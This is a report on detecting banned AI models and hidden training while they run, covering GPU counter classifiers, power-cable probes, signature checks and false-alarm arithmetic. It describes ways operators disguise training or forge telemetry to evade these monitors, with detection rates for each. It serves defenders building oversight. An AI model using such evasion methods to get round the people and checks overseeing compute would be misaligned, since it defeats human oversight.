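# Detecting Prohibited AI Models While They Run

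## What it means to look for a model while it runs

An AI model consists of its weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and its architecture, which is the arrangement and size of the layers that use those numbers. Both are stored in ordinary computer files. A government that bans a particular model can search for those files. It can also use run-time detection, which means monitoring computers and trying to recognise the model while someone is using it. Cloud companies, chip makers or international inspectors might do the monitoring.

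Recognising a banned model while it runs is still mostly a proposal, and no known system in government or industry does it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, gives one of the more direct versions of the idea, in which chips would run only approved models as part of an international halt on frontier AI research. Inspectors could use an allowlist of permitted models, which excludes all others, or a blocklist of prohibited ones. Scher finds that the evidence favours an allowlist, because nobody can reliably show that a given model lacks a dangerous ability. The closest precedent is digital rights management, the cryptographic locks on films and software, which has a poor record.

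Researchers who have surveyed the field agree that the tools are immature. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research and development. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that treaty proposals still relied on hardware mechanisms that do not exist in a form fit for enforcement. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposed agreements. Seven include on-site inspections, but only four include devices on or beside the chip to verify what it is doing.

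### Why a search for files is not enough

Investigators usually recognise a known file by its hash, a short string that a standard procedure computes from the file's contents. According to NIST, the US standards institute, any change to the input will very probably produce a different hash. Hashes are therefore good for exposing tampering, but they are a poor way to find a file whose owner wants it to go unrecognised. Changing the last digit of one weight among billions leaves the model behaving as before but gives the file a hash that matches no list. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, rewrites nearly the whole file, and fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, can do the same. The owner can also encrypt the file so that a search finds nothing readable.

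A model must be decrypted before it can run. According to the documentation of OpenVINO, a toolkit for running models, developers may keep a stored model encrypted but must decrypt it before loading. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that models in general need direct access to the values of their weights to perform multiplications. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, is not yet practical at the scale and speed that large models require. The weights must therefore exist in usable form somewhere in the hardware, and a chip must do the arithmetic, which takes memory, time and electricity.

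This argument has limits. Running a model removes the encryption, but a quantised or fine-tuned copy is still altered when it runs. An inspector also may not be able to read the decrypted weights, even though they are somewhere in the hardware. Confidential computing, a hardware protection that encrypts a workload's memory so that the host machine cannot read it, can keep the decrypted weights inside the chip's private memory. An observer may then be able to detect only the side effects of the computation.

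### A banned model on one rented chip

Suppose a customer of a cloud company rents a single H200 and uses it to serve a banned model with 14 billion weights, also called parameters. The H200 is a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) made by Nvidia. A GPU is a chip that does many multiplications at once and has its own memory, separate from the computer's main memory. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 28 of the H200's 141 gigabytes of memory. Quantised to four bits per weight, it would need only 7 gigabytes.

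In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) ran two open models of this size, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, on one H200. Neither model is banned, but their use here shows that the set-up is ordinary.

It is also much smaller than what most proposals cover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its scheme to work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, and a single rented GPU falls far below that. Rules on training can ignore small customers because training a frontier model takes enormous resources. But a ban on using a finished model has to cover small customers too, because inference (running a trained model to produce outputs) needs few chips.

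### One request, step by step

The customer normally rents a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares a physical computer, called the host, with other virtual machines. A program called the hypervisor divides up the host and keeps its customers apart. To start the service, the machine's ordinary processor uses the driver, the software that passes instructions to the GPU, to set aside GPU memory and copy the weights into it. The weights stay there for as long as the service runs.

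When a user sends a prompt, the GPU first processes all its tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel, in a phase called prefill. It stores intermediate results for each token in a working area called the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Prefill keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, and their speed limits how fast prefill runs.

The second phase is decode, in which the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the GPU cannot produce a single user's answer all at once. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) explains that every step loads all the weights and the cache from GPU memory. For the 14-billion-parameter model, a 500-token answer means reading 28 gigabytes of weights 500 times, or 14 terabytes, although a busy service can use each reading for several users. The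 arithmetic units are idle for much of this time while data loads. According to *The Cost of Context* (2026), prefill draws high power for a short time, while decode draws less power for longer.

The weights don't change during any of this, but they do during training. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs, divides a training step on a single GPU into three parts. The forward pass sends data through the model, much as prefill does. The backward pass computes the gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce the error. The optimiser then uses the gradients to update the weights.

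Training leaves traces that inference lacks. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*), so the two together take about three times as much as a forward pass alone. Memory use also follows a pattern, according to a tutorial from PyTorch, the widely used AI software library. Intermediate results build up during the forward pass and are freed during the backward pass while gradients accumulate, and the optimiser then adds records of its own. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the weight update distinguished training most clearly in a GPU's power draw. Model size alone does not show whether a GPU is training or running inference, since they also fully fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the same single H200.

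Most published detectors look for these traces of training. A customer who only serves the banned model produces none of them.

### Four questions an observer can ask

An observer who sees signs of activity on a GPU can try to answer four questions, each harder than the one before:

1. Is this AI work at all, or something else, such as graphics or a scientific simulation?
2. Is it training or inference?
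3. Which architecture is it?
4. Which weights are they?

For the rented H200, the answers to the first two questions are "AI" and "inference", which also describe every lawful chatbot in the same data centre. Knowing the architecture narrows the field to the banned model, its fine-tuned descendants and any unrelated model with the same architecture, but only the weights distinguish the banned model from the others.

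Detection gets harder as the physical differences between workloads shrink. Training includes stages that inference lacks. Two architectures differ in the number and size of their multiplications, which can alter timing and power. But two models with the same architecture and different weights perform nearly the same operations in nearly the same order, just on different numbers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that cloud providers could probably tell large-scale training from inference but could not verify which model a customer had deployed without seeing code or data.

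Most experiments have tried to identify the type of workload, which is easier than identifying the model. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier separates training from everything else. Gargiulo and Kulp sort recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, but did not try to tell Qwen3-14B from Phi-4. In Kimpson's (2026) *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the operator declares what the GPU will run, the verifier records what that work looks like, and a detector flags whatever departs from the recording. This works like an allowlist and is harder to evade, because an evader has to imitate one particular workload and not merely avoid looking like training. In principle, the method could also flag an undeclared model, but Kimpson did not test this. The prohibited work was always training, and every AI workload used the same small architecture of 168 million parameters.

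Whether the ban covers a fine-tuned copy is a legal question that measurement can't settle. The copy's weights differ from the original's, sometimes only slightly, so whoever writes the ban has to say how much change makes a new model.

### Where an observer can stand

What an observer can learn depends on where the observer looks, and each place needs somebody's help.

| Place | What is visible there | Whose help it takes |
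|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Type and number of chips rented, hours of use | The cloud provider |
| Host software | Telemetry, the machine's routine readings of its own power, temperature and memory use | Whoever runs the host machine |
| GPU driver | Requests for memory and computation on their way to the GPU | Whoever controls the driver, and probably the chip maker |
| GPU memory | The weights themselves, unless encryption hides them | Whoever runs the host, and the customer if confidential computing is on |
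| Power cable | The current that the GPU draws, moment by moment | Whoever can let an auditor into the building |
| Network | Amount and timing of data going in and out | The cloud provider or the network's owner |
| The model's outputs | The text that the model returns | Nobody if the service is public, otherwise the customer |

Billing records are hard for customers to falsify, but for the rented H200 they show little more than that one GPU is in use. Network traffic also reveals less here than in a large cluster. Baker and colleagues propose tapping the data that AI chips exchange, but a model that fits on one chip produces no such traffic, so the network carries only its incoming prompts and outgoing answers.

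Researchers measure power at the cable because the measurement does not pass through the operator's software. Kimpson, like Gargiulo and Kulp, clamps a probe around the cable that feeds the GPU, and both papers describe this as a channel that works without the operator's cooperation. However, the operator would still have to let a regulator into the building. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. The method is also further from use for inference than the experiments on training might suggest. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, rates monitoring power and cost during inference as speculative and finds no vendor offering it as a governance product.

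Outputs are a different kind of evidence because they depend directly on the model's weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) defines inference verification as confirming that a specific model produced a given text, either by running the model again or by statistical comparison. Both methods require the text, which a private service may never show to outsiders.

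### Who might hide the model

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of evader. A tenant rents computing power and controls only the software inside the rented machine. The cloud provider owns the hypervisor, host and hardware, and can monitor the tenant on the regulator's behalf. An operator owns or runs the hardware and controls everything on it, while an outside regulator tries to observe what it runs.

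The customer with the rented H200 is a tenant. A tenant can rename files, quantise or fine-tune the model, and mix its requests with other work, but cannot rewrite what the host reports about the GPU. An operator can do all of this and rewrite the reports too. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could invent telemetry, or replay readings from an authorised job while a hidden one runs, and that no improvement to the classifier would help. Rahman and Tajdari accept this. Their results hold against an operator only if the chip itself prevents anyone from switching off, altering or faking the readings. A probe on the power cable removes the need for that protection, but someone has to stop the operator from tampering with the probe.

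Rahman and Tajdari also argue that tenants and operators face the same physical obstacle, because the backward pass uses energy whoever runs it. This is a good reason to expect training to be hard to hide. But it doesn't help find a banned model that someone is only serving, because a permitted model with the same architecture would use about as much energy for the same work.

If governments do not trust the monitoring, they have cruder options. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how states could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers full visibility into every workload. The last resort it considers is switching off the chips, which would stop every permitted model as well as the banned one, and letting inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power.

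## Classifying workloads from cloud records and GPU counters

Cloud companies already record what their customers rent and how heavily they use it, so the cheapest way to look for a banned model would be to reuse those records. Heim and colleagues studied this option in March 2024. Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained models on that scale. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The approach still depends on how much a cloud company can learn about a customer's work without reading the customer's code or data.

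### What cloud companies already record

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and read a sample of privacy policies. Providers kept customers' names, payment details, and billing records showing which chips each customer had rented and for how long. To maintain their machines, they also logged power consumption and the traffic between machines. Some logged how busy each chip's cores and memory were. The providers did not collect customers' code, data or models. Their terms generally let them access these only with the customer's permission, to keep the cluster working, or when the law requires it.

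Billing records alone can rule out large training runs for most customers. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Very few customers rent that much, so a provider could study those few closely and ignore the rest. Heim and colleagues expected more detailed measurements to separate large training jobs from large inference jobs, because training keeps the chips busy at a fairly constant rate while the load on an inference service usually varies. A training cluster also exchanges little data with the internet during a run.

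Cloud providers can easily close a customer's account, and often do. But they cannot tell which model a customer has deployed without seeing code or data, so they cannot cut off service on the basis of the model. Heim and colleagues thought further technical work might change this.

One result that Heim and colleagues cite comes closer to recognising a model. Other researchers trained classifiers on records of more than 3,000 GPU jobs from MIT's Supercloud, and these told ten model architectures apart with 95% accuracy. But choosing among ten known architectures is easier than identifying one among everything a cloud customer might run. Heim and colleagues also cautioned that the researchers in such studies had mostly run the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and fewer kinds of hardware than a real cloud has. They warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error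 meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

### Who can read a GPU's counters

The most detailed readings in regular use come from counters on the GPU. Software reads these counters through NVML, Nvidia's management library, which reports measurements such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Whether a cloud company can read the counters depends on how it connects the GPU to the rented machine.

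A provider can split one GPU among several virtual machines or give the whole GPU to one, which is called pass-through. According to Nvidia's *Monitoring GPU Performance*, the hypervisor cannot monitor a GPU in pass-through, and only software inside the customer's virtual machine can. Google Cloud likewise tells customers who want NVML readings to install a monitoring program on each of their machines, which requires administrator rights on those machines.

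With pass-through, the readings come from a machine that the tenant administers, which weakens Rahman and Tajdari's assumption that a tenant cannot alter them. A customer serving a banned model on a rented H200 could leave out the monitoring program or alter what it sends.

Some providers can also collect GPU readings without going through the customer's software. The *GCE GPU monitoring guide* by abhijithmp and Ketkar, written for Google Cloud customers in 2026, distinguishes readings that a program inside the customer's machine collects from those that Google gathers through its own infrastructure. The range of these infrastructure readings varies with the generation of GPU, and Google does not offer them for "spot" machines, the cheap capacity that a provider can take back at short notice.

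Owners of GPUs increasingly gather this telemetry for their own purposes. Nvidia now offers a free service called Fleet Intelligence, in which a program on each machine sends power, temperature and utilisation readings to Nvidia to help find faults and idle chips. The service shows that collecting readings from a large fleet is practical, but joining is voluntary, so an operator with something to hide can stay out.

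### A classifier built on nine counters

Rahman and Tajdari published the most thorough test of what these counters reveal in June 2026. Their classifier takes nine readings once a second:

- GPU utilisation and memory utilisation
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor cores and of the memory
- the rate of data moving to and from the GPU over PCIe, its connection to the rest of the computer

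Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 has these counters, and reading them does not measurably slow the work. The counters do not contain any part of the model or its data.

The utilisation counters are also cruder than their names suggest. GPU utilisation is the percentage of time when at least one program was running on the chip, according to Nvidia's *nvmlUtilization_t*. Memory utilisation is the percentage of time when the chip was reading or writing its memory. A calculation that uses only a fraction of the chip can therefore register as 100% GPU utilisation.

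To learn how readings from these counters vary with the type of work, Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip with 6 gigabytes of memory to Nvidia's B200 with 192. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total. Of these runs, 867 were training, and the researchers disguised 421 of those. Another 352 were inference, mostly by language models. The remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs.

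They cut each recording into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long, and computed 166 numbers for each window. Most of these are simple statistics, such as the average and spread of each reading. Others measure how a reading changes over time, such as whether power rises and falls in a regular rhythm or how quickly memory use settles after a job begins. They then classified each window with a random forest, which here is a set of 400 decision trees. Each tree sorts the window through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the forest combines the trees' answers into an estimated probability that the GPU is training a model.

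The classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of windows from runs it had not seen before. It caught 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows that contained no training (its false-positive rate). Longer windows hardly improved accuracy, which was already 98.15% with five-second windows.

The classifier also worked on types of GPU that were not in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari left out each type in turn, trained the classifier on the other eight and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy was 100% on eight types and above 99% on the ninth, the B200. This accuracy depended on training with a variety of GPUs. Classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, which is worse than chance. A regulator would therefore need recordings from a range of hardware, but would not necessarily have to rebuild the classifier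 for each new chip.

These tests did not cover some conditions that matter in a real cloud. No run used more than eight GPUs. All the chips were Nvidia's, so the results may not hold for Google's or Amazon's own AI chips. Rahman and Tajdari also did not test inference services with many simultaneous users, which is how most companies serve language models. Nobody knows how often the classifier would mistake such a service for training.

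### Where the signal comes from

For a model with 14 billion weights, inference takes about 28 billion operations per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. In training, the backward pass raises the total to about 84 billion. Someone who wants to hide training can spread this work over a longer time or do less of it, but cannot avoid it entirely.

Rahman and Tajdari infer from this that training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. The ratio is more certain for arithmetic than for energy, because moving data also takes energy, and a lightly used service moves a lot of data per token during decode. The extra arithmetic is still a good reason to expect training to look different from inference. But no NVML counter reports how many tokens the GPU has processed, so the classifier cannot calculate energy per token. It has to tell the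 two apart by how power, memory and utilisation change over time.

A single summary measure would not be enough to classify workloads. Rahman and Tajdari tried sorting jobs by arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it reads from memory. They ran 286 non-training configurations on one type of H100, and 101 (35%) fell within the range typical of training. Prefill, unlike decode, matched training almost exactly in some cases.

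Changes over time are more revealing. Training repeats the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update, which can produce a regular pattern in power readings. For the hardest cases, the most useful evidence was total energy used, the relation between power and memory use, and how memory use levelled off at the start of a job.

The classifier first uses all the available features to separate AI from other work. It then separates the AI work into training and inference, without using absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari removed these levels so that the classifier would not learn patterns specific to the models and chips in their collection. This makes it better at detecting training by an unfamiliar model, but it also discards some information that might help distinguish one model from another.

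### How well the classifier catches disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier in five rounds. In each round they devised new ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier to detect them. By the end they had 20 families of disguise. To estimate how well the classifier would detect a kind of disguise that was not in its training data, they left out one family at a time and tested the classifier on that family.

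| Broad class of disguise | Detection by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detection after it had learned from other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the GPU appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory, or imitating other software | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Making training resemble inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combining methods on a single GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading disguised training over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
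| Exploiting knowledge of the detector itself | Not tested | 43–87% |

Without this preparation, the classifier was easy to fool, and it missed one disguise completely. After learning from other disguises, it caught an average of 95.2% of training that used an unfamiliar one, when the evader did not know how the detector worked. The average was 92.2% when evaders who did know were included. Once the classifier had seen examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Gargiulo and Kulp later gave 98.2% as the average for unfamiliar disguises, but that figure is the classifier's accuracy on the whole collection.

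The multi-GPU result is encouraging for rules on large training runs. GPUs that train a model together have to exchange data in characteristic patterns, which give the classifier more evidence. Disguising a training run also slows it down, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that the slowdown would make disguise uneconomic for a frontier model. But a customer training a small model with no urgent deadline might accept the delay.

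The classifier did worst against evaders who could study it. Their disguises fooled the previous version up to 94% of the time, and the retrained version still missed more than half of the hardest kind. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier, but an evader would not need to steal theirs because they have published it. A regulator would have to build a different version and keep it secret. The experiments also left out evaders who write their own low-level GPU code, which would give them finer control over what the chip does.

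All of this assumes that the operator has not forged the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) tests signals that do not rely on the chip maker's counters.

### Every inference job gets the same label

The classifier detects only training, so it labels a workload "not training" whether the GPU is serving a banned model, serving a permitted model, rendering a film or sitting idle. The two-stage version can separate inference from non-AI work, but it has only one label for inference, so neither version can identify which model a customer is serving.

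If the classifier flagged the customer with the rented H200, that would be an error, and there is no reason to expect the error more often with a banned model than with a permitted one. The customer also doesn't need any of the disguises in the table. The classifier would probably detect it if the customer began to fine-tune the banned model, since the collection included 42 undisguised runs of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. But it would classify fine-tuning of a permitted model the same way.

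A different classifier might be able to tell some language models apart using the same counters. Rahman and Tajdari recorded inference by models ranging from TinyLlama, which has about a billion weights, to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. Models of such different sizes should differ in memory use and power, but Rahman and Tajdari gave all these runs the same label and did not report trying to tell the models apart. The WAVE study did separate families of inference work, but it used much more detailed counters, and collecting them slowed the GPU to a small fraction of its normal speed.

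Memory use is the most obvious clue, but both quantisation and the serving software can obscure it. If the software reserves a large block of memory in advance for the key-value cache, the counter shows the size of the whole block instead of the model's size. Even a perfect measurement of size could not distinguish a prohibited model with 14 billion weights from permitted models of the same size.

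### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a counter-based detector for banned models were as accurate as Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is for training. There is no experimental evidence that this is possible, since the classifier's error rates come from an easier task. But applying those rates shows how such a detector would perform in a large cloud, where nearly all jobs are lawful.

If 1 job in 10,000 is prohibited and the detector makes one decision per job, a million jobs would require 100 decisions about prohibited jobs and 999,900 about permitted ones.

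- With a recall of 98.9%, the detector flags about 99 of the prohibited jobs.
- With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, it also flags about 30,600 permitted jobs.

Only 99 of roughly 30,700 flags would be right, or about 0.3%. The detector would wrongly flag about 309 customers for every one it correctly identified. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, more than 97% of flags were right, because 62% of their runs were training. How useful a flag is depends on both how common the prohibited activity is and how good the detector is.

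For half of the flags to be right, false alarms would have to fall to about 99 per million jobs. That is a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, roughly 300 times lower than the measured rate. Proving that a detector had reached this rate would also be hard. By a standard statistical rule, 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires running about 30,000 representative permitted jobs without a single false flag, and Rahman and Tajdari had 537 runs that did not involve training.

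A long job makes the problem worse, because the false-positive rate applies to each half-minute window. A service that runs for a day contains 2,880 windows. At a rate of 3.06%, about 88 of them would raise a false flag, so a provider that acted on any single flag would soon accuse almost every customer. The provider has to decide how much evidence justifies suspecting a job.

The provider could reduce false positives by raising the threshold, the probability above which the classifier flags a job. Rahman and Tajdari expect cloud companies to prefer a high threshold, to avoid wrongly flagging customers, and a regulator looking for secret training to prefer a low one. But a higher threshold misses more prohibited jobs. If it cut the false-positive rate to 1 in 10,000 and the recall to 50%, the detector would catch 50 prohibited jobs and flag 100 permitted ones, so only a third of the flags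 would be right. The missed jobs would probably include the well-disguised ones, because a good disguise lowers the classifier's confidence.

Another option is to require several flags before acting. If each mistake were independent of the last, this would work very well:

| Flags required in a row | Prohibited jobs caught | Permitted jobs flagged | Share of flagged jobs that are prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
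| 1 | 99 | 30,600 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 98 | 936 | 9% |
| 3 | 97 | 29 | 77% |

In practice the mistakes would be correlated, because a permitted job that resembles a prohibited one in one half-minute will usually resemble it in the next. If 1% of the permitted jobs always resembled prohibited ones, about 10,000 innocent customers would come under suspicion however many flags the provider required. A detector of banned models would be most likely to wrongly flag customers running a permitted model with the same architecture as a banned one, and more readings of the same kind would not clear them.

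The remaining option is to confirm flags with different evidence. If the provider gave every flagged job a second test, and that test caught nearly all the prohibited jobs while wrongly confirming no more than about 1 in 310 of the permitted ones, half of the confirmed jobs would be prohibited. The second test would have to make different mistakes from the first, so it could not be another classifier using the same counters. It would also have to be quick, because at one hour of staff time per flag, the 30,700 flags in the example would take about 15 people a full year.

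Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they plan to run, comparing the declaration with the automated classification, and investigating where the two disagree or the classifier is unsure. Banks handle suspicious payments in a similar way. They would also reduce false alarms by checking only customers who rent enough hardware to train a frontier model. That filter wouldn't work in a search for small banned models, because a customer with one GPU may be breaking the rules.

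It could instead begin with customers the provider already has some reason to suspect. If 1 in 100 of their jobs were prohibited, about a quarter of the flags would be correct at the same error rates. The provider would still have to check the flagged jobs. A customer serving a banned model could also declare a permitted one with the same architecture, and the provider could not detect the false declaration from the nine counters.

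## Measuring a GPU's power draw from outside

Because an operator can forge a GPU's counters, an inspector may prefer to measure the electricity in the GPU's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp tried this on an H200 in autumn 2026, as did Kimpson. The customer in the running example rents the same kind of chip.

### How a current probe works

Both studies used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of finely wound wire that closes around a cable without touching the metal inside. When the current in the cable changes, so does its magnetic field, which produces a small voltage in the coil. A circuit turns this voltage into a record of the current. Because the coil does not respond to a steady current, both studies measured only fluctuations that repeat at least 34 times a second, not the GPU's total power consumption.

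The signal goes straight from the cable to the inspector's recorder, so the operator cannot edit the recording. The operator can change the current by changing what the GPU does, but this usually takes extra time or computing power.

The cable is inside the server, so somebody has to open the machine to fit the coil. Baker and colleagues suggest using tamper-evident packaging and cameras to expose tampering. Inspectors would also need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and could compare the readings with the heat the building gives off. The coil can miss some current even without tampering. Kimpson notes that the GPU in these experiments also drew some current through its slot on the circuit board, which the coil did not pick up.

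The operator also has reason to distrust the inspector, because a sensor could be used for spying. Other researchers have used physical measurements to recover a model's architecture. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple, open design, that the operator take apart a random sample of the devices, and that inspectors read the logs on site under supervision. Nuclear inspectors already work in a similar way.

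### Recognising training in five seconds

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings. They recorded each of 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training. The other 250 recordings cover 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, copying data and leaving the GPU idle.

Their classifier is a two-stage random forest, like the one Rahman and Tajdari built for GPU counters. It uses 30 measurements of each recording, most of which describe how the signal divides between slow and fast fluctuations. It correctly classified 97% of recordings of models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training", the most common class, would have scored 55%.

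The equipment could be fairly simple. The original recordings contain about 10 million samples per second, but accuracy fell only to 95% when the researchers cut this to 38,000, slightly less than the rate of a music CD. Almost all the useful signal is in fluctuations slower than 20,000 per second.

The weight update is the most visible part of training and reveals that training is taking place, even though it is much shorter than the forward and backward passes. Those passes consist mostly of large multiplications, which keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy, and they look fairly similar to each other in the recording. The update does very little arithmetic on each weight but reads and writes a lot of memory, so the current dips briefly while the arithmetic units wait for data.

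The 97% figure doesn't measure how often the classifier would mistake an ordinary chatbot for training. All the inference recordings resemble prefill, and none includes decode, which waits on memory as the weight update does. The recordings also come from a single GPU.

### How well the probe catches disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference and recorded each one ten times on each of the 17 models, adding 680 recordings. They tested one classifier trained without any disguised recordings and another trained on the three disguises other than the one being tested. The ranges below reflect how much detection varies between models.

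| Class of disguise | Detection by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detection after it had learned from other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the timing of training (two disguises) | 74–100% | 100% |
| Mixing full training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing lightweight fine-tuning with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an extra test for the weight update | 90–100% | 98–100% |

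Lightweight fine-tuning was hardest to catch because it changes few weights, so the update is very short and barely affects measurements taken over a whole recording. The extra test looks for a single brief dip of the right kind. Its threshold caused no false alarms on the recordings the researchers used to choose it, but it caused some on other recordings.

The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a one-day job would take from about a day and a half to more than three days. Someone fine-tuning a small model might accept that delay.

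Training a classifier on disguised workloads can also make it flag honest ones. Kimpson rebuilt both classifiers from the published recordings and tested them on recordings of a much smaller model. The classifier trained on disguised workloads labelled every window of ordinary prefill as training. The other made this mistake in only 2.4% of windows, but it completely missed one of the hidden training runs. The two studies used different sampling rates and filters, which may explain part of the problem. Still, an inspector using a ready-made classifier could not have known in advance which result to expect.

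### Recording the permitted work instead

Alternatively, inspectors can record the operator's declared work and flag whatever departs from it. Scher and Thiergart proposed this approach, which Kimpson calls the signature check. Inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code during the recording, so they know what is really running. They then give up that access and rely on comparing later work with the recording. They do not need examples of prohibited work to build this detector.

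Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tried this with sensors outside the chip. The test used 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200. The declared work consisted of idling and running prefill and decode on one small language model. Everything else counted as undeclared, including ordinary training, five kinds of disguised training and several non-AI programs.

The detector is an isolation forest trained only on recordings of declared work. An isolation forest is a set of decision trees that split the data at random points. Unusual recordings take fewer splits to separate from the rest, so they get higher scores. Kimpson scored five-second windows and used a separate day's recordings of declared work to set the score at which a window counts as suspicious. The monitor raises an alarm when three out of five successive windows are suspicious.

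With a complete set of recordings, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, disguised or not. Kimpson also hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside a day of declared inference. The monitor caught all of them. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, and the median delay for the rest was 3 seconds.

The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. It raised no false alarms during that half hour of decode, but the test was too short to establish the true rate, which Kimpson estimates could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs. As with the counter-based classifier, false alarms from a signature check would therefore far outnumber real offences.

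The disguises may also have been easier to detect than a determined operator's would be. None exploited knowledge of the detector, and the collection did not include the mixture of lightweight fine-tuning and inference that Gargiulo and Kulp had found hardest.

### When the recordings are wrong

A signature check can be no better than its recordings of permitted work. If those recordings are incomplete or corrupt, the check can fail in two ways.

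The monitor fails loudly if the inspectors forget to record something the operator is allowed to do, because it then raises an alarm whenever that activity happens. In one of Kimpson's tests, the recordings left out idling, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. This makes the monitor useless, but the inspectors can at least see that something is wrong.

A silent failure is more dangerous, because the monitor misses hidden work and raises no alarms on permitted work. Inspectors can cause one by accident. They use some recordings to teach the detector what is normal and others to set the alarm threshold. If a workload appears only in the second group, the detector scores it as abnormal, and the inspectors set the threshold higher to avoid flagging it. The higher threshold can also let hidden training through. When Kimpson deliberately recreated this mistake,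 the monitor missed all 188 episodes. An operator can produce the same result by secretly running prohibited work while the inspectors are recording.

Inspectors therefore have to control what runs during the recording and then test the monitor with work that should trigger it. One such test showed that the silent monitor in Kimpson's experiment flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. But a monitor can pass an easy test and still miss well-hidden work, so the test has to resemble what an evader would do.

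Both precautions become harder when the prohibited work is inference with a banned model. For a realistic test, the inspectors would probably have to run the banned model themselves, or something very close to it. They would also have to check that the customer was not already serving the banned model during the recording, since its activity would then count as normal. Measuring the current cannot show this, so they would need to examine the weights or rely on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it has loaded. Kimpson compares the problem to nuclear disarmament, where inspectors can check warheads against a template but must first establish that the template is a real warhead.

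### Fewer meters, further from the chip

Putting a coil on every data-centre GPU would take millions of devices. According to Baker and colleagues, measuring individual chips precisely might even require changes to server design. A few standard electricity meters could cover a whole building, but with much larger errors.

A building's power meter may be enough to detect a large training run. The GPUs in such a run calculate together and then exchange results, so their combined power rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a sonar method to track this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, using a meter that takes two readings a second. The best disguise hid training from up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day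 of monitoring still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, training with this disguise took about two to four times as much computing as usual.

This method does not work for detecting a customer who is serving a banned model. Serving software constantly adds and removes users' requests, so Kimpson and colleagues assume that inference has no steady rhythm. The method is also designed to find the main job in a building. In the simulations, that job had 90% of the power available for AI work and eight smaller training jobs counted as background, so one rented H200 would be too small to pick out.

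Inspectors might instead compare the total energy that a GPU uses with the amount of work its operator has declared. The reasoning starts from a simple sum:

*total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead*

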